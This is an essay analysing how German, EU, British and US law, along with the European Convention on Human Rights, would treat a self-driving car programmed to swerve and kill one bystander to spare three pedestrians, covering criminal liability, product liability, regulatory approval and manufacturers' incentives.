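Kirchmair takes two cases from German criminal law. In Josef Kohler's, from 1915, a motorist kills somebody whichever way he steers. In Hans Welzel's, from 1951, a railway official saves a crowded passenger train by switching a runaway freight car into a siding, where it kills three workers. Unlike the motorist, the official could have avoided killing anyone himself by leaving the points alone.

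Wörner's *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0") applies German criminal law to the official. He knowingly killed three workers to save 50 passengers, which is homicide unless he has a defence. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act, making it lawful, if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Steering the freight car into a herd of sheep would qualify. But most German lawyers hold that lives cannot be weighed against one another by number, so the lives of 50 passengers do not outweigh those of three workers.

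Under Section 35, an excused act remains unlawful, but the person is not punished. The excuse covers only people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and the official has no such tie to the passengers. Courts and scholars have therefore developed an unwritten excuse for hopeless conflicts like his.

Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Autonomous Driving*, connects Welzel's case with doctors who took part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and later argued they had prevented something worse. Some higher courts spared such doctors punishment in the first years after the war, but the Federal Court of Justice, set up in 1950, has never done so.

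People must tolerate a justified act, but the workers in the siding could lawfully have used force to stop an official whose act was merely excused. A law requiring officials to switch the points would go further than an excuse, because it would make the killing lawful in advance.

### A programmer has more time

Wörner thinks the programmer is in the same position as the official but cannot use the official's excuse of acting under the pressure of an emergency, because nobody's life is in immediate danger while the programmer is writing code. She concludes that the law neither justifies nor excuses software that favours a car's occupants over uninvolved people. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that kills one bystander to spare three pedestrians.

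A prosecutor who adopted this view could charge only individuals, because Germany has no criminal liability for companies. The charge could be intentional homicide, since under German law a person who foresees a possible death and accepts it acts with intent. An engineer who wrote a rule for exactly this emergency could hardly deny having foreseen it. Finding a responsible person would be much harder if the swerve came from a neural network that hundreds of people had helped to train.

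Wörner rejects two lines of defence as solutions to the dilemma. One, which she associates with Eric Hilgendorf, relies on permitted risk. On this view, society lets companies sell cars even though some will kill people, so an engineer whose software makes everyone safer has not created a forbidden danger. The argument is weaker for people who usually walk alone, because their risk may rise.

The other defence, which she links to the criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, relies on a conflict of duties. The engineer must not program the car to kill either the bystander or the three pedestrians. Since no design satisfies both duties, the law cannot punish the engineer for breaking one of them. Wörner denies that such duties conflict. Someone who shares her view could add that nobody has to sell the car.

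The programmer seems to me closer to Kohler's motorist than to Welzel's official. The official could leave the railway points alone, but a car needs an instruction for every situation, and on a bend it has to steer even to stay in its lane. Still, a company lawyer advising engineers who might go to prison will plan for the stricter view.

### What the family could claim

The bystander's family would probably receive some compensation fairly easily. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for deaths that its operation causes, even if nobody was at fault, and the family can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, as Wörner notes. So the unclear rule affects who ultimately pays more than whether the family is paid.

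The family could also sue the carmaker and the supplier of its driving software under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but they would not have to prove carelessness.

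A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family's best argument is that people on a pavement are entitled to expect cars to stay off it. The manufacturer could reply that courts must consider what the public at large may expect, and the public includes the three people in the road.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a layperson can follow. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective. It must also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give machine learning as an example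 of such complexity. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

These presumptions work best when nobody knows why a product failed. Here the family may know exactly what the car did and why, and the dispute is over whether the car should have done it, which cannot be settled by disclosure.

### How far does compliance protect the manufacturer?

A court must also presume a defect if the family shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. This would be simple to show if a clear rule banned cars from ever driving onto an occupied pavement. A breach of the duty to "minimise risks" is harder to show, because the manufacturer can point out that the swerve had the lowest expected deaths of the three manoeuvres.

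An unclear rule also weakens the manufacturer's defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements, and under the European Union's recitals, compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect. A manufacturer will struggle to prove this when the same rule would also have allowed the car to brake. Type approval is not enough, since an authority that permits a design does not require the company to choose it.

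A precise rule would protect the manufacturer at the victims' expense. If the law required every car to spare the larger group, the manufacturer could argue that it had no choice, and victims might lose their product liability claims. In Germany, they could still claim from the car's keeper. Countries without keeper liability would need another way to compensate people hit by cars that were following the rule. The EU's product liability directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot hold anyone liable under it.

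The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) tried to reassure manufacturers by comparing collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to reduce such risks. The commission thought the same principle should apply to these systems.

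The comparison fits a sensor that fails despite careful testing, but here the car hit the bystander because its software worked as designed. American airbags of the 1990s are a closer parallel. They saved many adults but killed some children in minor crashes, even when they inflated as designed. Carmakers later made them less forceful. The commission's standard of reasonable effort also differs from EU product liability, under which a careful manufacturer can still have to pay for harm caused by a defective product.

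### What the approval authority could do

The KBA, Germany's approval authority, could inspect the software for the weights that produced the swerve. The car would have broken the Mercedes rule if it gave its occupants double weight, but not if it weighted everyone equally. The authority could still argue that the swerve violated traffic law or the constitution, or cite the decree's clause on revoking permits, though almost no vehicle could satisfy that clause if officials applied it literally.

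The KBA would also have to defend its own approval. If the manufacturer had disclosed how its cars treat larger groups, the KBA had accepted that treatment. If not, the manufacturer could reply that it had not been asked for this information on any form. The Ethics Commission anticipated part of this problem in rule 10, which shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies responsible for policy and legal decisions.

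### Britain and the United States

British law separates compensation from blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A company designated as the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard for approval. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or suspend the authorisation.

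The bystander's family would therefore have an insurer to claim from, and the regulator would have a company to question. But the regulator would still have to decide whether a careful and competent driver would have swerved. The Act doesn't give engineers a defence to homicide. English law has traditionally rejected necessity as a defence to murder, most famously in 1884, when judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. But a prosecutor would first have to prove intent, which would be difficult if a death was only one of many possible results of the code.

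In a 2023 search, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas in the United States, so much would depend on ordinary product liability. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. The bystander's family would propose, as the alternative, a car that brakes in its lane. The manufacturer would answer that the expected deaths were 1.5 for braking and only 0.9 for swerving. If the car had instead braked and killed the three pedestrians, their families could use the same figures to argue that it should have swerved.

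This test therefore tends to favour counting victims, which the stricter German view forbids. Some states also let juries ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, and a jury might well sympathise with someone who died on a pavement. Complying with a federal vehicle safety standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from such claims, and no federal standard covers these crash decisions.

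### No ruling yet

No court appears to have decided whether a manufacturer may program a car to hit one person to spare others. The closest case was the Uber crash in Tempe, which involved a programmed trade-off in the form of delayed emergency braking, but no court ruled on whether that design was lawful. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within days, and in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety operator, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

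Other cases could also easily end in a settlement, which sets no precedent. EU courts may restrict access to documents and hearings to protect trade secrets, so a judge might see a car's ethics setting without other manufacturers or the public learning what it was.

### The right to life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life. It binds governments, not carmakers, but they must take reasonable precautions against deadly risks as well as refrain from killing. Kirchmair notes that these precautions include regulating the dangers of road traffic.

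Kirchmair accepts that a law ordering cars to spare the larger group would interfere with the right to life, even though it would also serve the duty to protect it. The exceptions listed in Article 2, such as defending someone against unlawful violence or making a lawful arrest, don't cover traffic accidents. He nevertheless concludes that Article 2 neither prohibits nor requires the law, and that national governments may have some discretion.

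Kirchmair relies partly on *Finogenov v. Russia*, which concerned the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. Security forces pumped gas into the building to overcome armed hostage-takers, and more than a hundred hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not in itself violate Article 2. In his reading, the decisive point was that the hostages had a real chance of survival. The court did find that the authorities violated Article 2 in how they planned and carried out the rescue.

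The case supports the view that a state may sometimes put innocent people at risk of death to save lives. But Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, whereas the bystander gains nothing from the swerve. He answers that all road users share similar risks and would have reason to prefer protecting the larger group if they did not yet know which group they would be in. This resembles the Ethics Commission's vaccination argument and has the same difficulty with people who rarely travel in groups.

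Kirchmair also suggests that the duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when people in the smaller one are almost certain to die. *Finogenov* offers little support for this because those people would have no real chance of survival, so the argument rests almost entirely on the number of people in each group.

The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger, by contrast, considers it unlawful to program an algorithm to choose the option that kills the fewest people. Kirchmair reports her reason as being that offsetting lives against one another would violate human dignity in Austria as well as in Germany. Other Austrian lawyers disagree. Austria's constitution, unlike Germany's, has no explicit general guarantee of dignity, so her position needs more argument there.

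Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects the broader objection that dignity rules out any algorithm that makes life-and-death decisions. States already distribute risks of death in advance when they require vaccinations, allocate donor organs or, as the United States did during the Vietnam War, draft soldiers by lottery. She argues that such rules respect dignity if they distribute the risks fairly. The lottery is a weak precedent for a rule that always spares the larger group, though, because it gave everyone in the draw the same chance of being drafted.

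She also thinks that a government could fulfil its duty to protect life by regulating crash algorithms. This conclusion seems stronger than any claim that Article 2 dictates the choice between one person and three. If Germany approved cars without examining how they divide deadly risks, the bystander's family could complain to the Strasbourg court about that failure, and so could the families of three people killed by a car that braked. Kirchmair expects that only a ruling from that court will settle what the Article permits.

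### What manufacturers do with the uncertainty

For a manufacturer with engineers in Germany, the legally safest response to an unclear rule is probably to program cars to brake without leaving their lane. On the strict view, the railway official acts lawfully if he leaves the points alone, and a car that never swerves towards anyone is the closest equivalent. The company may have to pay more compensation for three deaths than for one, but it can insure itself against those claims, whereas no insurance can protect an engineer from prison.

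Compensation rules also create incentives. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court may reduce a manufacturer's liability if the victim was partly at fault. The table applies this rule to the three manoeuvres at the bend, assuming that the manufacturer is liable in every case and that each death costs it €1 million.

| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths | Expected cost if nobody was at fault | Expected cost if the pedestrians were half to blame |
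|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1.5 | €1.5 million | €0.75 million |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.9 | €0.9 million | €0.9 million |
| Steer into the wall | 1.2 | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

A company that minimised its own costs would swerve in the first case and brake in the second. This would in effect give careless people less protection, although no German or EU rule requires it. Damages also tend to be higher when the victim supported a family, so a company that followed costs closely enough would also favour people of working age. I know of no manufacturer that programs cars this way, but expected cost is one of the few figures manufacturers can use where the law sets no weights.

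Lawyers' advice can make the uncertainty worse. The law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) that German courts might use the commission's non-binding rules for guidance on liability. It then summarised rule 9 as requiring manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people harmed, but the commission had written only that such programming "may be justifiable". A manufacturer that followed the summary could have programmed its cars in a way the commission had never clearly approved.

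Selling the same car in several countries multiplies these problems. EU governments may not depart from the directive's liability rules unless it allows them to, but criminal and constitutional law still differ from country to country. German criminal law can apply when any part of an offence took place in Germany, even if the engineer works only on exports. In principle, it could apply to code written in Stuttgart for a car that swerves and kills someone in California, where a jury might have blamed the company if the car had not swerved. The manufacturer could change the setting at each border or use the most cautious one everywhere. Von Ungern-Sternberg proposes that the countries party to the Geneva and Vienna conventions on road traffic agree on at least some common rules.

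An unclear rule also discourages companies from keeping good records. A memo explaining why the car gives a bystander's death the same weight as a passenger's would help a regulator, but a claimant's lawyer could use it against the company in court. Carmakers have reason to fear such evidence. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that the company had saved a few dollars per car by leaving the Pinto's fuel tank poorly protected. A judge later cut the award to $3.5 million.

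The directive only partly corrects this incentive. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has and to compile new documents from it, but cannot recover path scores that the car never stored. Under the directive's recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product cannot log information that the law requires it to log. German law does not require cars to log rejected paths, so a manufacturer that leaves them out faces no such presumption. If lawmakers required cars to log these paths, a car that could not do so would be presumed defective, and manufacturers would have a strong financial reason to record them.
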